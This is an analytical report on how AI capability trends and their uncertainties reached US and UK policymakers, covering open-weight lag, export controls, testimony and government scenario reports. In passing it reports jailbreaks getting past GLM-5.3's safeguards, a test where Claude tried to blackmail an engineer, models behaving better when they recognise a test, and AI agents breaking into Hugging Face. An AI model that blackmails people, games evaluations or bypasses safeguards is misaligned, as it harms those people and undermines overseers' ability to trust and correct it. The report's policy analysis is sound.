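The most influential US government decision on open weights came in July 2024, in a report that Executive Order 14110 had requested from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA found too little evidence of danger to justify restricting open-weight models at that point. It recommended that the government instead collect and evaluate evidence about their risks, and remain able to restrict them or take other action if the evidence changed.

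Whether that approach works depends heavily on the lag. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so the useful warning has to come from closed models, and the lag is the time left to act before open-weight models have the same capability. With a year's notice, an agency can test a closed model, consult and write a rule. Three months is probably too short to write a rule, though it is enough to warn the operators of important systems.

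AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can run the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use such a window by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, write that models with strong abilities of the same kind arrived five months later. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

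Finding a weakness early doesn't help users until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese AI by what it can do and not only by how far behind it is. This is right for deciding whether a model is dangerous, since a model that can build attacks on hospital networks is a threat even if closed models are two years ahead. The lag is more useful for estimating when such a model will arrive.

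In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It found that American companies widely use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. The foreword states that the assumption that Chinese models "remain safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The report's recommendations include building an American alternative and tracking where companies use Chinese models.

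The evidence for that sentence is mixed. The chairmen cite GLM-5.3, which they describe as comparable to Mythos Preview five months later. But Barry's estimate of the lag, published a month before their report, was six to seven months. GLM-5.3 came out no later than mid-September, so a lag of six months or more would put it level with closed models from mid-March or earlier, before Mythos Preview. The chairmen's use of the word "safely" is easier to defend, because even a six-month lag leaves little time to secure a country's networks.

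### Two readings for export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Some people see a lag of a few months after four years of controls as proof that the controls have failed, while others think it shows that they leak and need tightening.

People who think the controls have failed point to efficiency. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. They argue that Chinese labs have learned to need fewer chips because chips are scarce. People who want tighter controls answer that the labs got around the rules. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports the select committee's finding that restricted chips reach China through sophisticated smuggling networks. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the committee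 that China's weakness in chips, capital and talent pushes it towards illegitimate methods, which would mean the controls are having an effect. According to CyberScoop, an earlier report from the same committee advised the government both to strengthen export controls and to prepare for them to fail.

The lag doesn't measure the effect of export controls, which is the difference between the lag today and the lag there would have been without them. Amazon faces no export controls, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind the frontier at release, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. Access to chips is clearly not the only thing that determines an open-weight model's lag. A company's willingness to release the weights of its best models also matters, and distillation may too.

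Better evidence on whether export controls work would start with where Chinese labs get their compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That suggests the controls have limited the supply of chips inside China, but it leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. The case that controls have failed would be strong if Chinese labs could stay three months behind using only chips made in China. If their best models depend on smuggled or rented American chips, there would instead be a strong case for closing the gaps in the controls.

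A new US rule may supply some of this evidence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies have needed a licence since November 19, 2026 for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

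Less frequent releases would increase the average lag. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer near the frontier and released a major model every six months, each two months behind, its lag would climb from two months to eight between releases and average five. With a release every 12 months, the lag would reach 14 months and average eight. The real increase could be larger, because less compute would probably also make each new model weaker. It could be smaller if other labs filled the gaps between releases, as Zhipu did in cybersecurity between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

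The clearest test would compare labs that relied on rented foreign chips with labs that did not. If only the first group falls further behind in 2027, the controls work when the government enforces them. If neither group does, efficiency or distillation probably explains the short lag. The comparison should use private benchmarks and count how many customers each lab can serve, since a chip shortage may limit a company's business before it affects its best model's score. A simultaneous crackdown on distillation, which the House chairmen also want, would make the result harder to interpret because it too would lengthen the lag.

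## Trend figures in testimony, submissions and official reviews

The House chairmen who reported on Chinese open-weight models used a lag figure to argue for particular policies. Witnesses and research groups in Washington have used other trend figures the same way since at least 2023. Their statements are good evidence of which figures and caveats reached lawmakers, but much weaker evidence that the figures changed anyone's mind.

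### Amodei on biological risk, July 2023

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the most important thing to understand about AI was how fast it was advancing. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying three factors. He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year.

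He didn't multiply the factors, but together they imply growth of 5.7- to 20-fold a year, or about 180- to 8,000-fold over three years. The two hardware factors alone give 2.8- to 10-fold a year, a range that includes Epoch AI's later estimate of fivefold annual growth in training compute.

Amodei based his warning about biology on different evidence, a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge an attacker would need. They found that it could supply some of the difficult steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said that, by a straightforward extrapolation, systems might well fill in the rest within two to three years. But the growth rates don't show how many of the missing steps a model with 180 times the inputs would supply. He described the results only in general terms, presumably to avoid helping an attacker, and offered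 senators a private briefing.

Amodei's written warning applied only if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. The spoken version, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, leaves out that condition. According to The Washington Times (2023), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said at the same hearing that several witnesses had put some of the worst biological dangers two years away, and that the time might be shorter. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also testified, so Blumenthal may have had their estimates in mind too.

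### METR's letter to the White House, March 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. METR answered on March 15, four days before it published its research on time horizons. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) reports that the time horizon grew more than a hundredfold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and that the trend implies AI will handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts" within another five years.

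The published figures support this projection. A time horizon of 59 minutes that doubles every seven months reaches 167 hours, a working month, in a little over four years. An official who used the letter's numbers, which were lower bounds, would have got a different answer. Another hundredfold increase on 30 minutes gives 50 hours, a little over a working week.

METR was more careful in public. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) limits the projection to "a large fraction" of software tasks that take people days or weeks. The letter's passage on time horizons doesn't mention software or the 50% success rate, and gives no range of dates, although the full paper does. A 50% success rate is also hard to reconcile with expert-level performance.

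Besides the trend, METR's letter quotes predictions by AI executives to make its case, and cites a survey in which experts gave AI more than a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2028. It also reports METR's own finding that AI matched the 37th percentile of human experts on AI research tasks.

### Congressional hearings in 2025 and 2026

On September 17, 2025, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited METR's work to a House subcommittee (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025, official transcript). He said that the length of tasks AI agents can perform doubles every four to seven months, and that GPT-5 could do tasks that take engineers two hours and 17 minutes. If the trend continued, he said, agents could do an eight-hour workday after two more doublings, or in eight to 14 months.

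Hammond's arithmetic was right, since two doublings take the figure to just over nine hours. But he left out the 50% success rate and the uncertainty. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, published four months later, was 3.6 hours with an interval of 2 to 8 hours. The top of that interval was the full workday that he had said was two doublings away. PYMNTS's *US House Panel Examines AI's Rapid Advances, Risks and Impacts* repeated the two-hour figure as a plain statement of what GPT-5 could do.

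None of the six members who spoke in the first round of questions asked about the doubling time. The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, asked when AI would start to create its own AI, an event she called the singularity. Hammond called 2026 "pretty aggressive" and leaned towards 2029. Within minutes, Representative John McGuire attributed the 2026 date to Hammond.

Members of Congress seem to respond more to stories about what a model did than to trend figures. At a June 2025 House hearing on competition with China, Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test scenario in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

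Feith (2026), of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17-fold by 2027. The testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

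Feith usefully gives a range as well as a median for the number of smuggled chips. If the median is a third of China's total, its other chips come to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and smuggled chips would make up anywhere from 18% to 55% of its computing power. At the low end, the export controls are mostly working despite some smuggling, while at the high end smuggling is China's main source of computing power. Feith takes the smuggling as a sign that the controls are working, because Chinese firms wouldn't smuggle chips if they had enough. Rinehart (2026), who testified at the same hearing, discussed the gap between AI's results on single tasks and its effects on the whole economy.

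Each of these speakers asked for something specific:

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Secure the supply chain from chipmaking equipment to stored models; require safety tests before release; fund research on measurement |
| March 2025 | METR | White House consultation | Better security at AI developers; measurement standards; preparations for reporting and oversight rules; data on automated research |
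| September 2025 | Hammond | House Oversight subcommittee | Real-time monitoring of frontier models; tighter chip controls; research on controlling AI; new government institutions |
| June 2026 | Feith | Senate Banking Committee | Six bills, mostly on chips, chipmaking tools and model theft; closer oversight of the Commerce Department |
| June 2026 | Rinehart | Senate Banking Committee | Scenario planning; better data |

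Amodei, Hammond and Feith all wanted to keep advanced chips from adversaries, though they cited very different figures. The trends they presented supported acting soon but did little to help lawmakers choose between policies.

On September 30, 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026), who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, reports that Claude could speed up the code that trains a small model threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. That is a doubling every 2.7 months, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend. He also reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research, up from under 1% in February. This figure comes from Anthropic and depends heavily on what counts as leading.

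In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, told the same senators there was roughly a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He presented this as a personal guess, so it was easy to distinguish from a measurement. Painter (2026) is the president of METR, whose best-known work is a trend line. He began *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* with the need for reliable information about what AI systems have done.

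### Comparing METR's requests with the Action Plan

A citation is poor evidence that a figure influenced a decision, because officials often look for figures to support decisions they have already made. Figures can also have influence without being cited, and METR's letter explicitly allows the government to reuse its contents without attribution. Better signs of influence are distinctive wording that reappears in the official text, a policy change soon after the evidence arrived, and officials' own accounts of why they acted, though each can have other explanations.

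The White House published its plan four months after METR's letter. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) doesn't mention METR or time horizons, but some of its items resemble METR's requests:

| METR's request | Closest item in the plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Work with leading developers on information security and internal controls | Agencies work with developers to protect AI from hackers and insiders; standards for high-security government data centres | Close on security; nothing on developers' internal controls |
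| Standards for measuring dangerous abilities, including long-horizon autonomy, automated AI research and evading human control | CAISI tests frontier models for cyber and weapons risks | Cyber and weapons only, with no standards for developers |
| Prepare rules for reporting large training runs, outside review of safety plans and stronger security | None | The plan calls the revoked Biden order, which had required such reports, the start of an "onerous regulatory regime" |
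| Measure how far AI is automating research at developers and in other critical industries | Statistical agencies study AI's effect on jobs | Both name the same Census Bureau survey, for different purposes |

METR's figure shows a trend in how long AI can work independently, which is most relevant to measuring long-horizon autonomy and automated AI research. If the figure had impressed the plan's drafters, the plan would most likely ask for those measurements, but it asks for neither. Its closest requests, on security and weapons testing, can be justified without a time-horizon trend. This is decent evidence that the figure had little effect on the text.

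The similar wording in the two documents is not very distinctive. Both mention insider threats, which were already a standard concern in AI security. Both also name the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, but the Census Bureau was already using it to track AI adoption, and METR's letter mentions a pending request to expand the survey.

The overlapping items could have come from many other sources. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. A House task force had already published 89 recommendations in December 2024. The House Science Committee (2026) notes that many of these align with the plan, including one to advance AI evaluations.

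The White House plan includes a research programme on understanding and controlling AI, which resembles METR's suggestion of more research on proving systems safe. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan justifies the programme on the grounds that unpredictable AI is hard to use in high-stakes national security work.

METR's letter may still have added to a general sense in the White House that AI was moving fast, which comparing texts would not show. Matching text also doesn't mean that agencies acted. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations and finds progress on most of them by late August 2026.

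### A clearer trail in California

The evidence of influence is stronger in California. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. They published their report in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 that September. In the law's opening findings, legislators credit the group with sound principles and repeat some of them almost word for word.

The academics pointed to rapid improvement in AI models since the veto. But the principles that legislators copied concern transparency and the balance of benefits and risks, with no growth figure. The case is good evidence that the report influenced the law, but much weaker evidence that a trend did.

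### When timing misleads

Timing is the easiest sign of influence to find and perhaps the most misleading. President Biden's executive order came three months after Amodei's testimony and set a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. But as Amodei mentioned in his testimony, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had raised similar concerns with senators in March 2023. Seven AI companies had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House days before the hearing.

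In November 2026, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier reached a wide audience through ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). It came two days after midterm elections that Democrats won heavily. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) cover both in one issue of the newsletter Transformer, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, and say voters' dislike of unchecked AI contributed to the election result.

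A month later, Congress was considering three serious bills that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The White House had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These measures resemble the METR request that had no counterpart in the Action Plan. METR's estimate, the election and the Hugging Face break-in could each have contributed, but the order of events isn't enough to tell which of them did.

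The public record also leaves out private conversations. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Sanders arranged a closed bipartisan briefing for September 16, 2026, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei's 2023 testimony also mentions private briefings for US officials. Such briefings leave no transcript, but they may well matter more than five minutes at a hearing.

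### Does more measurement still change decisions?

In 2026 some people in AI safety began to doubt that better capability measurements help. Their main complaint is that the time-horizon chart has been most useful to companies and investors. In January 2026 partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, chose the performance of long-running agents as the exponential curve most worth betting on. Critics also think people who use AI every day already have a good idea of what it can do. They would rather researchers measured things that imply a course of action, such as whether people can effectively monitor a model. Some worry that the chart serves as a target, as Moore's law did for chip companies.

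The last worry looks weak for the years the chart first covered. METR published the chart in March 2025, after companies had released every model then on it, so it can't have caused the growth it showed at the time, but it could have encouraged later investment.

A better reply is that governments need the warning more than investors do. Fox suggests that a policymaker with time for only one indicator should probably follow METR's chart, because much of AI research is software engineering and progress in software engineering could speed up progress everywhere else. His argument isn't evidence that officials have acted on the chart.

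The critics are probably right that another data point on the same trend changes little in Washington. Hammond's figure drew no questions in the first round, and the Action Plan left out the measurements that METR's trend was most relevant to. Congress showed much more interest after AI agents had broken into a real company. But people who could measure AI were useful then, because METR had investigated the break-in and could explain it to senators. An order to hire external auditors also achieves little without people who know how to test models.

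METR is also exploring tests closer to what its critics want, to see whether models would take catastrophic actions in practice, as well as whether they could. This is harder than timing software tasks because models often recognise a test and behave better during it. METR hopes realistic simulations will help but isn't sure they are feasible.

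## How government reports stated or dropped uncertainty

It isn't surprising that Hammond left out the 50% success rate, because a witness at a hearing has only a few minutes and is trying to make a case. Government scientists have far more room in their long technical reports, which include appendices on error. Colleagues then shorten these reports into summaries, press releases and factsheets. All the versions are public, so anyone can trace a number from the technical report to the news and see which qualifications were dropped.

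### Eight months or faster

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) shows in its section on AI agents that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. It puts the doubling time at roughly eight months, "as an estimated upper bound".

AISI gave eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, meaning that task length was doubling every eight months or faster. The appendix suggests a likely reason for giving an upper bound. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. If the later versions were better, the early part of the trend line is too high, and growth since then looks too slow.

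The executive summary describes the length of cyber tasks as "doubling roughly every eight months", without the bound. The UK government's press release used nearly the same words and also left out the bound. Its factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), has no growth figure.

Summaries usually make findings more dramatic, but this one made progress look slower than AISI believed. "Roughly eight months" suggests that ten months is about as likely as six. Adding "or faster" would have prevented this impression.

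Other figures lost details too:

| Finding | Technical text | Executive summary | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks | Doubles about every eight months, an upper bound | Doubles about every eight months | The same, for "some" cyber tasks |
| Lag of open models | Four months on one index; eight on METR's tasks, an upper bound | Four to eight months | Not mentioned |
| Expert time needed to get past safeguards | 10 minutes for one system and over 7 hours for another, on biological misuse | 40-fold difference between two models, for some kinds of request | Roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations |
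| Tests of skills for self-replication | From under 5% to over 60%, on 11 of 20 tests | From 5% to 60% | No figure |

AISI's "four to eight months" is two estimates from two tests, though a reader would probably take it as the uncertainty around one estimate. AISI suggests the results may differ because trailing developers optimise more for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. It writes in the summary that the gap narrowed over the past two years, but in the body that the gap narrowed until January 2025 and that the trend since then depends on the test.

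The press release changed the safeguards figure more. AISI compared two systems, released six months apart, on one kind of misuse. The press release described the result as progress "between model generations", which a comparison of two systems can't establish, although it added that protection varies across companies. In the same round of testing, AISI found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems.

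The best-preserved caveat was that the report is not a forecast. AISI put it in the introduction, and the press release has a version of it near the end. But the UK government also writes in the factsheet that it will use the report to inform policy decisions, which depend on what happens next.

### The estimate falls to 4.7 months

In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over two years, the length of tasks models can complete would grow 8-fold with a doubling time of eight months and about 34-fold with one of 4.7 months. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would reach tasks that take a full working day at the slower rate and most of a working week at the faster one.

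Some of the difference comes from the starting dates. AISI's December chart begins in early 2023, and the new estimate begins in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, so the older figure's average includes a slower period. Even so, the bound that AISI left out of the summary turned out to be right.

To check whether any single model was driving the result, AISI then refitted the trend with each model left out in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over two years, that range implies between 28-fold and 58-fold growth. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out errors in the task times and the chance that different tasks would give a different answer. The range covers models up to February, and the next two that AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were far above the trend.

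AISI's tests can't measure the upper limit of what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can do. Only six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It has few measured times for the six longest.

AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results across years. In its simulated network attacks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would do better with more. Newer models gain the most from a bigger budget, so the cap probably understates their ability more than that of older models, which would make the measured doubling time too long. Without the cap, however, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

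AISI states such a result well, omitting only an uncertainty interval. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a cyber expert 16 minutes, and limits that estimate to its own testing setup, the token limit, and tasks like those in its test set.

The news coverage kept more caveats than the government's own December press release. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* includes the token limit, the 80% success rate and AISI's doubt about whether there is a new trend. The token limit was included because the reporter quoted the sentence containing it. The article omits the 4.1-to-5.0 range and the shortage of long tasks, which appeared further down AISI's post.

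The article also introduces two errors. It credits METR with a 4.2-month doubling time for software work, but AISI calculated that figure from METR's results, at 80% success and without Mythos Preview. The headline refers to "earlier projections", although AISI had written that its fitted curve was not a prediction.

### 125-fold or 3,000-fold

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two very different figures for how much training compute could grow by 2030. The 3,000-fold rise in the main text comes from extending Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth over five years.

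The 125-fold rise appears in the box of key points at the start of the chapter, without a reference or starting year. The most likely explanation is that someone applied the same rate to three years instead of five.

A technical supplement to the chapter gives two more figures from a 2024 Epoch AI study, both measured relative to GPT-4. Existing growth rates imply a 10,000-fold rise in training compute by 2030, and chip production could support a 100,000-fold rise. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a 10,000-fold rise would mean a model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues put the largest recent training runs somewhere above 10²⁶ FLOP. The rise to 2 × 10²⁹ would be 2,000-fold from 10²⁶ and 400-fold from 5 × 10²⁶, both between the number in the box and the number in the main text.

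A range in the same box matters more than this discrepancy. According to the box, training methods will use compute two to six times more efficiently each year. The main text gives this range as the uncertainty around a best estimate of threefold, which the box leaves out. Over five years, annual gains of twofold, threefold and sixfold compound to 32-fold, 243-fold and 7,776-fold, respectively. The highest total is 243 times the lowest, while the two compute figures differ by a factor of 25.

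Bengio and colleagues seem to have made a compounding error themselves. They write that if efficiency improves at the upper end of current estimates, models could match today's abilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. At the upper estimate of sixfold a year, the saving would pass 100-fold within three years. Reaching 100-fold in five years takes only about 2.5-fold a year, which is near the bottom of their range.

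The box also predicts that AI will complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if current trends continue. It keeps the condition that tasks be well-scoped but drops the 80% success rate. The list of developments at the front of the report replaces that rate with "reliably", although an 80% success rate means failing one time in five. The main text, however, warns that 80% is probably too low for many professional uses.

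The uncertainty in the report's four scenarios for 2030 was better preserved. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a short summary for the public, gives the range of outcomes, including a slowdown or plateau.

### Twelve hours without an interval

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, is a planning document for all departments, written with AISI's help. It cites METR's estimate that time horizons at 50% success rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and reports early signs of weeks-long tasks. It warns that the benchmark covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy in the real world.

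The interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour figure appears neither there nor in the section on limitations, which returns to METR's data and warns that they don't measure messier kinds of work.

Both warnings are correct, but they concern what the 12-hour figure means, while the interval shows how precisely METR measured it. An official could accept both warnings and still believe the figure was a precise measurement of software ability.

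The starting point also needed a caveat, because GPT-4 already had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months is a doubling about every three months, but starting from March 2023 gives a doubling every 4.7 months. With the 2024 start, the two ends of METR's interval for the 12-hour figure give doubling times of 2.3 and 3.7 months.

The Government Office for Science does not build its scenarios on this trend alone. It scores the future on six uncertainties, such as capability, security and adoption, and combines the scores into five stories about 2030:

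| Scenario | AI progress | Main features in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited adoption, little disruption |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Open models nearly match closed ones, widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Economic boom, people still involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Many cognitive workers lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and pursues hidden goals |

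For the original 2023 set, the office started with 32 combinations, cut them to 13 coherent ones and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but it doesn't show which futures are likely. The new set uses the same approach, and likelihood estimates are outside its scope.

### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD scenarios that Bengio and colleagues borrowed have no probabilities either. Hobbs and colleagues, who developed them, judge that the evidence can't rule out any of the four. An annex shows what each scenario would mean for METR's trend, which makes the scenarios much easier to check.

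They assume that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months if progress continues. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time. If it stalls, task length doubles once more and stops. GPT-5 could complete 26-minute tasks with 80% success in August 2025, so these rules imply roughly the following for mid-2030:

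| Scenario | Task length at 80% success, mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 52 minutes |
| Progress slows | 12 hours |
| Progress continues | 140 hours |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month |

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the accelerating case "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the world of that scenario would arrive in 2027 instead of 2030 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration, a range of ten years. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the scenarios in a full-page box but leave out all of these assumptions.

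This otherwise careful annex gives GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success as 217 minutes in its text but 137 minutes in a table two pages later. METR's estimate at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so someone probably misread 2:17 as 217.

The definition of a month also varies. The annex's extrapolation stops at 43,830 minutes, which is a calendar month of round-the-clock work and over four times METR's working month of 167 hours.

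### What an official can do with each

Suppose an official must decide how soon hospitals have to replace old software. AI can complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, and the official is worried about attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, which is 5.3 doublings in task length away.

| What the official has read | Time until 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| Doubling roughly every eight months | 43 months |
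| Doubling every eight months or faster | 43 months at most |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 25 months |
| Doubling every 4.1 to 5.0 months | 22 to 27 months |
| "Not a forecast" | No date |

An interval is the most useful of these for setting a deadline, because a cautious official can plan for the early end. But it looks more complete than it is. Someone who planned for 22 months in February 2026 would have seen two models beat the trend by spring. An interval should therefore come with a list of what it leaves out.

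A one-sided bound is less precise, but it accurately reflects the evidence when researchers know the direction of an error but not its size. Officials can also use it to decide which way to adjust their judgments.

Verbal hedges work best for explaining what a number doesn't cover. For example, the UK warning about METR's benchmark would stop an official from concluding that AI can now do any 12-hour job. Hedges are poor at conveying how large the uncertainty is, since "roughly" might mean within 10% or within a factor of two. Readers also differ in how they interpret such words, which experiments have tested.

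A notice that a report is not a forecast mainly protects the publisher. AISI has a fair reason to include one, since measuring past models doesn't commit it to any view about future ones. But an official who needs to set a deadline will extrapolate the trend anyway, knowing less about its weaknesses than AISI does. A sentence explaining what would break the trend would help that official more than the notice does.

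Scenarios without probabilities help identify plans that would fail badly in some futures. The hospital official could check the software deadline against Open Frontier, where misuse is widespread, and against Slow Burn, where defences mostly keep up. If replacing the software early makes sense in both, the official hardly needs to know how likely each scenario is. Probabilities matter a lot when a measure is worthwhile in only one scenario, as many expensive measures are.

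### For and against attaching probabilities

The Government Office for Science leaves out probabilities because, it argues, even the range of possible outcomes is unknown under deep uncertainty, and neither more data nor calculation can resolve that. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted also had little confidence in their ability to predict progress to 2030.

There are also practical objections to giving the scenarios probabilities. The UK scenarios overlap, and the office expects the future to include elements of each, so it isn't clear what a 20% chance of Slow Burn would mean. Planners might ignore the least likely scenario, which would defeat the purpose of a stress test. A government probability for Take-Off would also make headlines, and the history of the eight-month figure suggests that the headlines would leave out its conditions.

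However, an official who has to divide a budget between these scenarios needs estimates of how likely each one is. If none are published, the easiest assumption is that all are equally likely. The UK scenarios would then imply a 40% chance that progress slows and a 20% chance that it takes off, and the OECD scenarios a 50% chance that it slows or stalls and a 25% chance that it accelerates. These percentages come only from how many scenarios the writers included and are not either organisation's estimates.

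Both organisations also already judge likelihood. The UK office writes that AI systems "will likely" be more autonomous by 2030. Even its lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's, which excludes the stall in progress that the OECD considers. Excluding a stall is a strong claim about probability, though it may be correct.

Data can narrow this kind of uncertainty, at least in part. In the OECD's stall scenario, the time horizon at 50% success levels off at about twice GPT-5's, or between four and a half and seven hours depending on the METR task set. By late 2026 the best models were at about 40 hours. This rules out a stall more clearly than it could have if Hobbs and colleagues had described the scenario only in words.

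Rough probabilities are often enough for a decision. For example, a safeguard that costs £100 million and prevents £1 billion of damage, but only if AI progress speeds up about threefold, is worth buying if the chance of that speedup is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues cite a METR pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that six years of progress would be compressed into two within the next few years. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

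The safeguard is worth buying under the experts' figure but narrowly not worth buying under the superforecasters' figure. An official who saw both would know that the decision is close and that evidence of AI doing month-long research projects should settle it. The OECD calls all four of its scenarios "plausible", which gives no such guidance.

The case for stating probabilities is stronger for narrow events with a date and a test than for whole scenarios. AISI could publish its estimate of the chance that AI will complete 40-hour cyber tasks by the end of 2027, with the conditions in the same sentence, and update the estimate whenever the trend changes. Departments could keep using the five scenarios to test their plans.

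## Past projections in official documents checked against outcomes

Nobody can check the UK and OECD scenarios until 2030, but the dates of several older projections have already passed. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), by a group of 75 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, said that capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, which no outcome could contradict. It also projected that by the end of 2026 some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest models published in 2023. This projection can be checked because it gives a quantity and a date.

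The table covers dated projections from official reports, from evidence given to governments, and from some independent researchers, including Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, who extended OpenAI's 2018 compute trend in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022). "Too low" means that AI advanced further than projected or reached the projected level sooner. The compute outcomes rely on Epoch AI's estimate that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The task-length outcomes rely on METR's finding that the best models of late 2026 succeed half the time on tasks of about 40 hours.

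| Document | Date | Projection | Target date | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, extended by Lohn and Musser | 2018, 2022 | Compute doubles every 3.4 months, so the largest run costs more than US GDP | 2026 | About $500 million a run | Too high |
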